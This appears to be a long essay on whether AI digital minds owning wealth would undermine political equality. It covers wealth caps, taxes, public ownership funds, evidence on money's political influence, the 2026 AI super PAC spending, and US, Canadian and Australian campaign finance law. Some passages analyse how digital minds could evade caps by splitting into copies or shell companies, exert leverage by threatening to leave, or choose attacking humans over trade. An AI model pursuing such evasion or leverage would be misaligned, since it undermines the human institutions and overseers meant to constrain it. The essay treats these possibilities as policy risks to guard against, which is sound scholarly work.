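The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should be extremely rich. In *Having Too Much* (2017) she argues that great wealth undermines political equality, and that money a person doesn't need in order to flourish would do more good meeting other people's urgent needs. In *Limitarianism* (2024) she suggests a political ceiling of around 10 million dollars, pounds or euros per person. Schwitzgebel tentatively suggests a stricter limit for AI systems that may or may not be persons, capping their income and wealth at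 a "generously middle class" level. He thinks such systems could be in practical slavery if they had no property, but could gain enormous power if their property were unlimited.

In the example polity, a $10 million cap would take $990 million from each digital mind. Shared equally among humans, the money would give each of them $99,000 and almost double their wealth. A digital mind would then be about 50 times as rich as a human, down from 10,000 times. If everyone spent 1% of their wealth on politics, the digital minds would together spend $10 million of the $2 billion total, or 0.5%, down from half.

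Robeyns's argument about unneeded money applies poorly to digital minds. A human with $500 million can hardly use another $10 million, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that a digital mind could spend it on faster hardware to fit more years of experience into each calendar year. The benefit would shrink only as the hardware neared its technical limits. Her argument about political equality doesn't depend on what money is worth to its owner, so it applies unchanged to digital minds.

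But a cap on personal wealth would be easy to avoid. A digital mind could control a fortune through a company with no members, of the kind Bayern described, and the money would then count as nobody's personal wealth. Extending the cap to companies would outlaw most large businesses. A digital mind might also divide its fortune among copies of itself.

### Taxes on capital and computing

Many governments would find taxes easier to introduce than a cap, and the Windfall Trust essay proposes taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them. At modest rates, such a tax may do little for the fair value of political liberties. If the digital minds earn 5% a year, the 5% levy that paid each human $5,000 would leave each digital mind with about $1 billion. A human who saved every payment for twenty years would double their wealth, ignoring interest, and each digital mind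 would still have 5,000 times as much. A higher rate would shrink the fortunes but give their owners more reason to move abroad.

A tax on computing power would be harder to dodge, because data centres are large and use a great deal of electricity. But it would take a larger share of income from poor digital minds than from rich ones. At a rate of 20%, a poor digital mind that earns $10,000 and spends $9,000 on computing would pay $1,800, or 18% of its income. A rich one that earns $50 million from land and shares and spends $1 million on computing would pay $200,000, or 0.4%. Humans who use AI tools would pay too. The tax might lead AIs to hire more people by making computing more expensive, but it would barely reduce the largest fortunes.

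### Shared ownership

The Windfall Trust essay suggests that AI companies could receive a share of their creations' earnings as a reward for making them. A public fund could take such a share instead and pay every human a dividend. In the example polity, a fund with a 40% claim on the digital minds' $100 billion would be worth $40,000 to each human. Each digital mind would keep $600 million, over 4,000 times as much as a human would have.

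Shared ownership promotes equality much more while AI systems are instruments, because equal shares would then close the gap completely. The fund's managers might still have great influence, which is one reason to prefer Edmundson's version, where citizens have an equal right to help control public assets and to benefit from them.

If the systems are persons, owning them in equal shares amounts to collective slavery. A state might try to avoid this by owning only the chips and renting them out. The state would then control the hardware that every digital mind in the country runs on, and it could silence a critic by refusing to renew the critic's lease.

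### Leaving AIs a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein's argument requires AIs to keep enough of their gains from trade, and the two warn that very heavy taxes could make AI property rights trivial. The payoffs in their paper give a rough idea of how much room this leaves for limits on ownership. The table applies invented rules to the AI's side of each bargain, without discounting.

| Rule | AI's gain per bargain | Bargains before trade beats attack |
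| --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 3 | 1,667 |
| 50% tax on gains | 1.5 | 3,334 |
| 90% tax on gains | 0.3 | 16,667 |
| Ceiling of 4,000 on lifetime gains | 3, then nothing | Never |

A proportional tax on an AI's gains from trade delays the point at which trading becomes worth more to it than attacking. If the AI discounts future gains, it would have to be about ten times as patient to prefer trade under a 90% tax. A cap on its lifetime gains removes the incentive to trade instead of attacking if the cap is lower than what it could gain by attacking.

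Robeyns's cap is milder than a lifetime ceiling because it limits only what an owner may hold at one time. An AI that wants to find prime numbers could stay under the cap by spending its money on chip time as it came in, but an AI saving for a $1 billion project would reach it.

An AI near the cap might also spend its surplus on politics, as Freiman's argument about limits on wealth would imply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs to invest in political influence or weapons as a condition of their economic rights. The penalties would depend on how useful the breach was to the AI, since buying influence may do no visible harm at the time. An AI with no political goals would still gain from trade under such a rule.

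Digital minds would also care about how the rules might change. Salib and Goldstein recall that the Portuguese Inquisition seized all the assets of the merchants it condemned. Foreigners who had lent those merchants money could not get it back, and became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. A wealth cap that applies to everyone and is known in advance is much less frightening, but a legislature could lower it once digital minds had something worth taking. Humans and digital minds might therefore both prefer to put limits on wealth in the constitution. Edmundson wants ownership settled there because the rich would otherwise undo any limits, and digital minds would want the constitution to keep humans from tightening them.

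## How wealth becomes political influence

Limits on ownership protect the fair value of political liberties only if wealth brings political influence, and political scientists have found it hard to measure how much influence it brings. Rich people can give money to candidates, run their own campaigns, hire lobbyists, buy media companies or threaten to invest elsewhere. Each method gets them something different, with different limits. Almost all the evidence concerns human donors in the United States, so we can only infer what it implies for digital minds.

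### Contributions

A contribution is money that a donor gives directly to a candidate, party or political committee. US law caps what one donor may give a candidate, so a single contribution rarely decides an election, but it may get the donor a meeting.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this to only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as senior officials in the other offices. If councillors behave the same way, Ruth gets three or four meetings about the hospital for each one that Ellen gets. But the experiment measured only access, and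 a legislator can meet a donor and still vote against what the donor wants.

The evidence that contributions change votes is much weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies. In roughly three quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect on legislation, or an effect in the wrong direction. The title refers to a puzzle raised by the economist Gordon Tullock. In 2000, defence firms gave candidates and parties about $10 million, while the government awarded over $130 billion in defence contracts. If contributions bought contracts at that price, firms would compete to give far more. The paper concludes that most of the money comes from individuals, who give because they care about politics or because someone they know asked them to, rather than as an investment.

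Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, tested whether firms' campaign contributions raise their share prices. Very close elections are decided almost by chance, so they compared firms that had given to narrow winners with firms that had given to narrow losers. They found no evidence that the firms backing winners did better.

Political contributions probably buy little influence because no court would enforce the sale of a vote, and a legislator who always obeyed one donor would anger other donors and the voters. But digital minds might not give for the same reasons people do. One with no interest in politics might give nothing, however rich it was, and one with a firm goal might keep giving until more money stopped advancing that goal.

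### Independent expenditure

An independent expenditure is money that someone spends to influence an election without coordinating with a candidate. In the United States, committees called super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums this way, provided they give nothing to candidates. Very rich people therefore fund elections mostly through super PACs, which spend heavily on advertising.

Advertising seems to change few votes when people already know which party they prefer. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact long before the election sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded. Campaigns were more persuasive in primaries,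 where party labels don't help voters decide because the candidates belong to the same party. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, found that television advertising mattered more in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. Money therefore probably has the most influence in contests that few people follow closely.

### The 2026 midterms

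Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First favours stronger safeguards, and Scripps News (2026) reported that half of the $80 million it had raised came from the AI company Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave money to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not be spent on elections.

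Voters would have struggled to tell who was paying for the advertisements they saw. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that both networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. Some of Public First's donors are anonymous. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that AI super PACs funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

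The table compares these networks with the two other large spenders from the technology industry. The figures for the AI networks and for spending by the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake come from NDTV Profit (2026). Fairshake's success rate is its own spokesman's claim. The figures for Elon Musk come from Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026).

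| Spender | Aim | Sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light, national regulation of AI | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with 2 races undecided |
| Public First | Stronger AI safeguards | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Fairshake | Favourable rules for cryptocurrency | $166 million | Backed the winner in 86 of 93 races |
| Elon Musk | Republican victories | $486 million | 2 of the 40 candidates he backed with $100,000 or more won |

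These success rates are weak evidence of how much the money affected the results. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it was more effective than Public First. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

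The two AI networks fought each other hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents. According to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a contractor to the immigration authorities, while one from Public First's side presented his AI law as the reason to elect him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

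Leading the Future had therefore kept an opponent out of Congress without getting an ally elected, and Public First had lost despite spending nearly twice as much. One race can't show what either sum achieved, because nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had taken part. Bores told the Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman then dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

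Spending on this scale can also influence politicians who haven't been targeted. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency. An advocate of AI regulation told the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that legislators in both parties were now "scared" of an AI version of Fairshake. CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (2026) notes that legislators whom the cryptocurrency industry had helped to elect then passed a law that suited it. But the fear lasts only while the spending works, and in 2026 Brown won back a Senate seat even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

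A donor cannot make a successful candidate keep a bargain. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Musk's results were the worst. He put at least $215 million behind Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who got less than 43% of the vote. Paxton's opponent made the money an issue, and some voters resented it. But voters were already angry about prices, the war with Iran and President Trump, and Democrats gained at least 45 House seats. Infobae's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026) puts his donations at $515 million and reports that he said he felt rather foolish but that things might have been much worse without the money.

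He might be right, since donors who spend most on races they fear losing will lose many of them even if their money helps. This bias makes money look less effective than it is, while Fairshake's record looked good because it backed so many favourites. Giving money to randomly chosen candidates would avoid both biases, but no donor has a reason to do it.

### Lobbying

Lobbyists try to influence politicians after the election. Their clients pay for contacts, time with officials, and drafts and data that overworked staff can use. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left office. Their skills hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

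*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. On most issues nothing changed, so the side defending the existing rules won. Richer groups also often faced rich opponents, as the AI networks did.

Lobbying can be worth paying for even when its effect is very small. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying barely changed an energy policy's chance of becoming law, but that the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the firms. By the same reasoning, a digital mind facing a 5% levy on $1 billion would gain by spending $1 million to make the levy three percentage points less likely, since it would save an average of $1.5 million in the first year alone.

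Lobbyists find it easier to block a law than to pass one. A US bill has to get through both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Digital minds that already owned great fortunes would only need to block new taxes or caps, while those that were still property would need to get new laws passed.

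### Media and platforms

Owners of media companies can influence which events people hear about, and campaign finance reports don't record the value of that influence. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compares American towns that got the conservative channel Fox News on cable early with similar towns that didn't. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. That difference is small, but the 2000 presidential election was much closer.

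An owner can also change an existing outlet. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, studied local television stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same areas, Sinclair's moved to the right and covered more national politics and less local politics. They also lost a few viewers. An owner who pushes too far loses the audience, and with it the influence, unless viewers have nowhere else to go. (Ruth's back page in the local paper would be worth more to her if the town had only one paper.)

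Platforms such as X, which Musk owns, also control which posts people see. A digital mind that owned such a platform could promote opinions far more cheaply than by buying advertisements.

### The threat to move investment

An investor can influence a government without spending anything on politics. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position, because officials need firms to provide jobs and growth and will look after them without being asked. Rules on election spending therefore don't limit this kind of influence.

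Elon Musk's businesses in Texas illustrate how much a wealthy donor can have at stake in an election. *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the governor's office oversaw more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for his companies. They run a car factory and a launch site in the state and plan a chip complex whose first phase should cost $55 billion. Musk's candidate for governor lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to freeze approvals for new data centres. Musk replied that "data centers in space" were "looking pretty appealing right now."

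A firm's threat to build elsewhere works best before it has built a factory, because a factory is hard to move. The threat is often a bluff. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, estimated that incentives change the decision of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. The rest would have come anyway, but officials can't tell which firms those are.

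Digital minds could leave more easily than most investors, though any land or data centres they owned would have to stay. Suppose the example polity funds its government with a 5% levy on all wealth, which raises $10 billion a year. If 25 digital minds left with their fortunes, the government would lose $1.25 billion a year. For humans to cause the same loss, 250,000 of them would have to leave. The 25 digital minds would have to agree among themselves, but they might not have to say anything in public, because a finance minister could calculate the loss.

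### Whether policy follows the rich

Other researchers have studied whose wishes become law without separating the channels of influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) took 1,779 policy proposals from American opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They compared the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th income percentile and organised interest groups. Changes supported by only a fifth of affluent people were adopted about 18% of the time, while those supported by four fifths were adopted about 45% of the time. After allowing for what the affluent and the interest groups wanted, Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

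Critics accept the data but dispute what they show. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that the statistical model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and argued that the method can miss real influence by average citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the middle and the affluent agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

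*Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns 2015) argues that even if only the affluent had influence, everyone else would usually get the policies they wanted, because the two groups' preferences overlap. Gilens replied that such representation is a coincidence, which would end if the two groups came to want different things. His reply matters more for a polity that includes digital minds. Middle-income and affluent Americans use the same roads and breathe the same air, but humans and digital minds might disagree much more often, for example over how much land and electricity should go to data centres.

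All of these studies treat a person at the 90th percentile of income as rich, which meant earning about $146,000 a year in 2012. Surveys reach too few billionaires to show what influence they have.

### How influence might grow with wealth

In *Digital identity*, a post to a mailing list, the neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg (2013) asked how many ordinary American families it would take to balance the wishes of Bill Gates. He put Gates's wealth at $67 billion and each family's at $200,000. If influence grows in proportion to wealth, it would take 335,000 families, and fewer if influence grows more slowly than wealth.

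To model his question simply, suppose that each person's political influence is proportional to their wealth raised to some power *a*. If *a* is 1, doubling your wealth doubles your influence. If *a* is 0.5, you need four times the wealth to double your influence, and only about 580 families could together match Gates's influence. If *a* is 0, wealth makes no difference.

In the example polity, a digital mind has 10,000 times a human's wealth, so it has 10,000 to the power *a* times a human's influence. With 100 digital minds and a million humans, the digital minds' share of all influence is

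100 × 10,000^*a* / (100 × 10,000^*a* + 1,000,000).

| *a* | One digital mind's influence compared with a human's | Share of all influence held by the 100 digital minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Equal | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 10 times | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1% |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 9% |
| 1 | 10,000 times | 50% |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 91% |

The same fortunes could therefore give the digital minds either minor influence or political control, depending on the value of *a*, which nobody knows. If *a* is 1, they need only one human on their side to get a majority of the influence. If *a* is 0.5, they would lose easily to united humans and could decide only questions on which humans split more evenly than about 50.5% to 49.5%.

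Even if *a* is 0.5, however, the polity would fail Rawls's test, because money alone would give a digital mind 100 times the influence of a similar human. A low *a* keeps digital minds from ruling humans but doesn't give humans equal standing. Robeyns's $10 million cap would cut the wealth ratio to about 50 to 1, but a digital mind would still have about 50 times a human's influence if *a* is 1, and about seven times if *a* is 0.5.

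The studies above don't determine the value of *a*. In Kalla and Broockman's first experiment, donors got three to four times the access. If the donors were ten times as rich as other constituents, *a* would be 0.5 to 0.6, and if they were a hundred times as rich, it would be 0.24 to 0.3. But the experiment varied what the offices knew about donations and didn't measure anyone's wealth. A meeting is also only one kind of influence, and there is no obvious way to add meetings to votes changed and laws blocked.

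The value of *a* also depends on how much of their wealth people choose to spend. Barrett calculates that $474 million, an earlier estimate of Musk's spending, was about 0.05% of his fortune, equivalent to someone with $400,000 spending $200. If everyone in the example polity spent that share, a human would spend $50 a year and a digital mind $500,000. A digital mind determined to stop a wealth cap could spend a hundred times as much, $50 million, and still have $950 million left.

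The value of *a* may change with wealth. Nobody can buy a television station with $100,000, so influence might jump once a fortune is large enough to buy one. Among the largest fortunes, influence might level off, as it seems to have done for the cryptocurrency industry in Ohio, or even fall if voters turn against the spender. Sandberg adds that the richest people today are far poorer than their governments, which was not true of the Medici in Florence. In the example polity, a government with $10 billion a year would have ten times as much as any one digital mind but a tenth as much as all 100 together.

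A digital mind could also get around a low *a* by dividing its money. If *a* is 0.5 and it splits $1 billion equally among 100 companies or copies that pursue the same goal, each has a tenth of the original influence, and together they have ten times the original. If it splits the money 10,000 ways, its total influence is the same as if *a* were 1.

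## Campaign spending limits and the equality argument in court

A legislature can cap what people spend on elections without capping their wealth. If nobody in the example polity could spend more than $1,000 a year on campaigns, the 100 digital minds together could spend $100,000, while the million humans could spend $1 billion. Canada and the United Kingdom limit election spending. The US Congress passed spending limits in 1974, but the Supreme Court struck them down two years later.

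Courts disagree about which purposes can justify limits on campaign spending. Under the equality rationale, a legislature may limit political spending so that wealth does not give some citizens more influence than others. Under the anti-corruption rationale, it may limit political money only to prevent the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of such an exchange. The US Supreme Court accepts only the anti-corruption rationale, which would not justify limiting the spending of a rich digital mind that is not trying to bribe anyone.

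### Giving money and spending it

Suppose Ruth wants to help elect a member of Congress who will keep the hospital open. She could give the candidate a cheque, which is a contribution, or spend money on her own to support the candidate, which is an independent expenditure. If she bought an advertisement and agreed its wording and timing with the campaign manager, it would be a coordinated expenditure. A contribution limit caps the cheque. To be effective, it must also cap coordinated advertising, because paying a candidate's bill helps the candidate as much as giving cash. A spending ceiling goes further and caps Ruth's independent expenditures.

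Congress adopted both kinds of limit after the Watergate scandal. In her dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan recalls one of the deals that prompted them. President Nixon's administration had decided not to raise milk subsidies. After meeting industry leaders, Nixon changed his mind and told his aides to have the dairymen reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced the increase.

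The 1974 law limited a person to giving each candidate $1,000 per election and to spending $1,000 a year independently for or against a particular candidate. It also capped candidates' total spending and their spending from their own money. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits and struck down all the spending limits.

They gave two reasons for the difference. One was that spending limits prevent more speech than contribution limits do. Printing leaflets, hiring halls and buying airtime all cost money, so a spending limit reduces how much people can say and how many others they can reach. A contribution is mainly a sign of support, and a larger one does not communicate much more than a smaller one. The candidate, not the donor, turns the money into speech. Ruth can still say whatever she likes about the hospital after she has given the maximum.

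The other reason concerned corruption. A candidate who needs large gifts may trade votes for them, and the public may suspect a trade even when none takes place. The justices considered independent spending less dangerous, because a candidate who has not arranged an advertisement is less likely to owe the spender anything and may not find the advertisement helpful.

Defenders of the 1974 law had also argued that it would make citizens' ability to affect elections more equal. The justices did not need that argument to uphold the contribution limits, since preventing corruption was reason enough. They did have to consider it for the spending ceilings, and they rejected it, writing that the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Justice Thurgood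 Marshall, dissenting in part, would have kept the limit on candidates' personal spending to give people without fortunes a fair chance of standing.

Contribution limits still make people more equal as a side effect. These are the current US limits, as Kagan and Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* give them:

| Recipient | Most that one person may give |
| --- | --- |
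| A federal candidate | $3,500 per election, so $7,000 for a primary and a general election |
| A national party committee | $44,300 a year |
| A state party committee | $10,000 a year |
| A super PAC | No limit |

If the example polity had the same rules, 100 digital minds could give one candidate a total of $700,000 directly, and the humans could match that by giving 70 cents each. But each digital mind could also give $10 million to a super PAC.

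### Corporate wealth and rich candidates

For a while the Court allowed one exception to its rule on independent spending. Michigan barred corporations from spending their general funds to support or oppose candidates, though they could set up separate political funds to which people knowingly contributed. The state Chamber of Commerce, most of whose 8,000 members were businesses, wanted to use its general funds for a newspaper advertisement. In *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld the ban by a vote of 6–3.

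The majority said that the law targeted "a different type of corruption". State law gives corporations limited liability, perpetual life and other advantages that help them build up huge sums. Those sums reflect the decisions of investors and customers, not public support for the corporation's politics. Marshall, who wrote the opinion, denied that the ban was meant to equalise speakers and said that wealth alone could not justify it. The dissenters thought it was still an equality argument. They had a point, because the harm Marshall described was unfair influence, which does not require anyone to make a deal.

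His reasoning would apply oddly to digital minds. They might live indefinitely without any help from company law, and if a legislature let them own property in their own right, a rich one would resemble a human billionaire more than the Chamber of Commerce. Austin would have applied to it only if it spent through a company.

In *Davis v. Federal Election Commission* (2008), the Court struck down, by 5 votes to 4, a law meant to help candidates who faced rich opponents. If a candidate for the House of Representatives spent more than $350,000 of personal money, the law let the opponent accept contributions of three times the normal size and unlimited coordinated spending from a party. It did not limit the rich candidate's own spending. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that candidates have different strengths, such as money, rich friends, fame or a well-known family name, and that voters should decide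 how much each counts. He added that candidates who pay for their own campaigns depend less on donors, so discouraging them does nothing to prevent corruption. By this reasoning, a digital mind that ran for office on its own billion dollars would pose less risk of corruption than most candidates.

After Davis in 2008, Congress could not justify even measures milder than a spending ceiling, such as uneven contribution limits, as a way to give candidates a more equal chance.

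### Citizens United and the identity of the speaker

*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) began when a nonprofit corporation wanted to offer a hostile film about Hillary Clinton on demand during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to pay for such broadcasts shortly before an election, or to urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The Court struck down both bans by 5 votes to 4 and overruled *Austin*.

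Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion rested on the claims that independent spending, including by corporations, does not give rise to corruption or its appearance, and that government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation. He reasoned that speech helps voters decide whatever its source, and that a government that can choose who speaks can indirectly choose what people hear. He also rejected the argument in Austin about the origin of corporate money, because individuals and newspapers also pay for their speech with money they made in the marketplace.

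The rule on speaker identity has exceptions, such as those for soldiers and prisoners. Kennedy left open whether Congress could restrict foreign speakers, and two years later, in *Bluman v. FEC*, the Court upheld a ban on spending by most foreign nationals. But the rule would make it difficult to limit a digital mind that spent through an American company. Even if the law gave the mind no rights, the company would be a protected speaker, and voters would have an interest in hearing it.

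In his dissent in the case, *Full text of Justice John Paul Stevens*, Stevens objected that Congress had put special limits on corporate campaign spending since 1907, and that the majority was treating a century-old distinction as if it had begun with *Austin*. He thought legislators may treat corporations differently because corporations are not members of society. This reasoning could justify limits on digital minds as long as they were only owners or instruments, but it would no longer apply if they became members of the demos.

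A federal appeals court soon went further in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, reasoning that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently. That ruling created super PACs. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona program that gave extra public money to candidates who were being outspent, as WVPE's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) recounts.

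### What counts as corruption

The justices also narrowed the anti-corruption rationale. Federal law had capped both what a donor could give each candidate and the total a donor could give to all candidates and committees, which was $123,200 in 2013–14. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court struck down the total cap 5–4 and left the limit for each recipient in place. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may target only a direct exchange of "dollars for political favors", not the access to officials or gratitude from them that a donor may gain.

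This definition excludes the extra access that donors gained in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. Such unequal access is the problem that concerns Rawls, but the Court considers it an ordinary part of democracy because politicians are supposed to respond to their supporters.

*National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, decided 6 to 3 on 30 June 2026, concerned limits on what political parties spend in coordination with candidates. Before the ruling, the limit for a national party ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state, and was about $32 million for a presidential candidate. The Court had upheld such limits in 2001. JD Vance, then running for the Senate, and Republican committees challenged them in 2022, and after President Trump took office, his administration stopped defending the law.

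Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, considered four possible justifications. He rejected Congress's original aim of reducing campaign spending, along with any aim of making speakers more equal. He held that a party's influence over its own candidates was not corruption. Donors' influence with officials had counted as a justification in 2001, but no longer did after McCutcheon. That left the aim of preventing donors from evading the contribution limit by giving to a party, which then pays the candidate's bills.

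Kavanaugh called this worry serious but thought that other rules were enough. A gift that a donor directs to a candidate already counts towards the donor's limit for that candidate, and parties must publish what they receive and spend. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely in state races, and that no evidence of this kind of corruption had emerged there. The Court overruled its 2001 decision.

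Kagan replied by following the money in a presidential race:

1. The candidate sets up a joint fund with his national party and its 50 state committees.
2. A donor writes the fund one cheque for $551,300, made up of $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state committee.
3. The state committees pass their shares to the national party, often within a day or two.
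4. The national party, now free of any limit on coordinated spending, pays the candidate's bills.

The donor has given no instruction, so the rule on directed gifts does not apply, but he has put almost 80 times the legal limit at the candidate's disposal. Kagan adds that a candidate could promise a subsidy in return for a gift to the fund, and that publishing the size of the gift would not reveal the promise. The case record includes an exchange in which a campaign sent its party an invoice for an advertisement the campaign had already made, and the party replied "Received. Will process". This suggests that a party's coordinated spending is not always speech by the party.

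Kagan's argument about evasion is the stronger one. The experience of the states is weak evidence against it, because the evasion she describes depends on 50 party committees collecting money for one federal candidate, and because people who make corrupt deals hide them. The majority argues more convincingly that the old limits weakened parties, which have to consider many candidates and issues at once, and favoured outside groups, which do not. According to figures it cites, political action committees raised over $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle and parties $2.7 billion. Kagan answers that the Court's own rulings created that imbalance.

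Both sides argued almost entirely about corruption. Kagan defended the limits as a way to prevent corrupt deals and did not claim that Congress may make citizens' influence more equal. Kavanaugh used a fairness argument to justify removing a limit, complaining that outside groups had an "unwarranted and unfair advantage" over parties. After 50 years, the equality rationale had no force in this part of US law, and nobody in the case tried to revive it.

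In the example polity, the $551,300 cheque is more than five times everything a human owns. If all 100 digital minds wrote one for the same candidate, they would give $55 million.

### Courts that accept the equality rationale

Courts in Canada, Australia and Europe accept equality as a legitimate reason for limiting political money, though they have struck down limits that went too far. The legal texts they apply leave more room for such limits. The Canadian Charter allows reasonable limits on rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society. Australia's constitution protects political communication only by implication, as a restraint on legislators rather than a personal right.

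Quebec's referendum law required almost all campaign spending to go through two official committees, one for each side. Robert Libman, a politician who wanted voters to abstain, could join neither. In *Libman v. Quebec* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the state may stop the most affluent from monopolising debate and drowning out people with less money. But it struck down the rules because they almost completely banned spending by anyone outside the committees.

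In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the same court upheld limits on election advertising by anyone other than candidates and parties, set at $3,000 in one constituency and $150,000 nationally. Stephen Harper, the future prime minister, had challenged the law as head of a conservative lobby group. The judges held, by 6 votes to 3, that wealth is the main obstacle to equal participation, and that Parliament could act on a reasonable fear of harm without proof that rich groups had swung elections. They also reasoned that limits on candidates are useless if their supporters can spend freely.

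The dissenting judges replied that a full-page advertisement in the main national newspapers cost about $425,000, so citizens who obeyed the limit could not speak effectively to the country. The problem is worse in the example polity, where a limit high enough to let one person buy the advertisement would be more than four times a human's wealth and 0.04% of a digital mind's. Even at the Canadian limit, each digital mind could spend more than a human owns. Humans could instead pool small sums in associations, which would need a higher limit than individuals. Canadian law forbids spenders from splitting into several groups to get around the limit, but this rule would be harder to enforce on minds that can copy themselves.

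In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), the High Court of Australia rejected a property developer's challenge to the state's caps on political donations. The main judgment held that equal opportunity to take part in political sovereignty is an aspect of the representative democracy that the constitution guarantees. It also recognised a subtler form of corruption than bribery, in which officials come to depend on their patrons and stop deciding questions on their merits. But in 2019 the court struck down the state's reduced cap on spending by outside campaigners, because the government had not shown why the cap needed to be so low.

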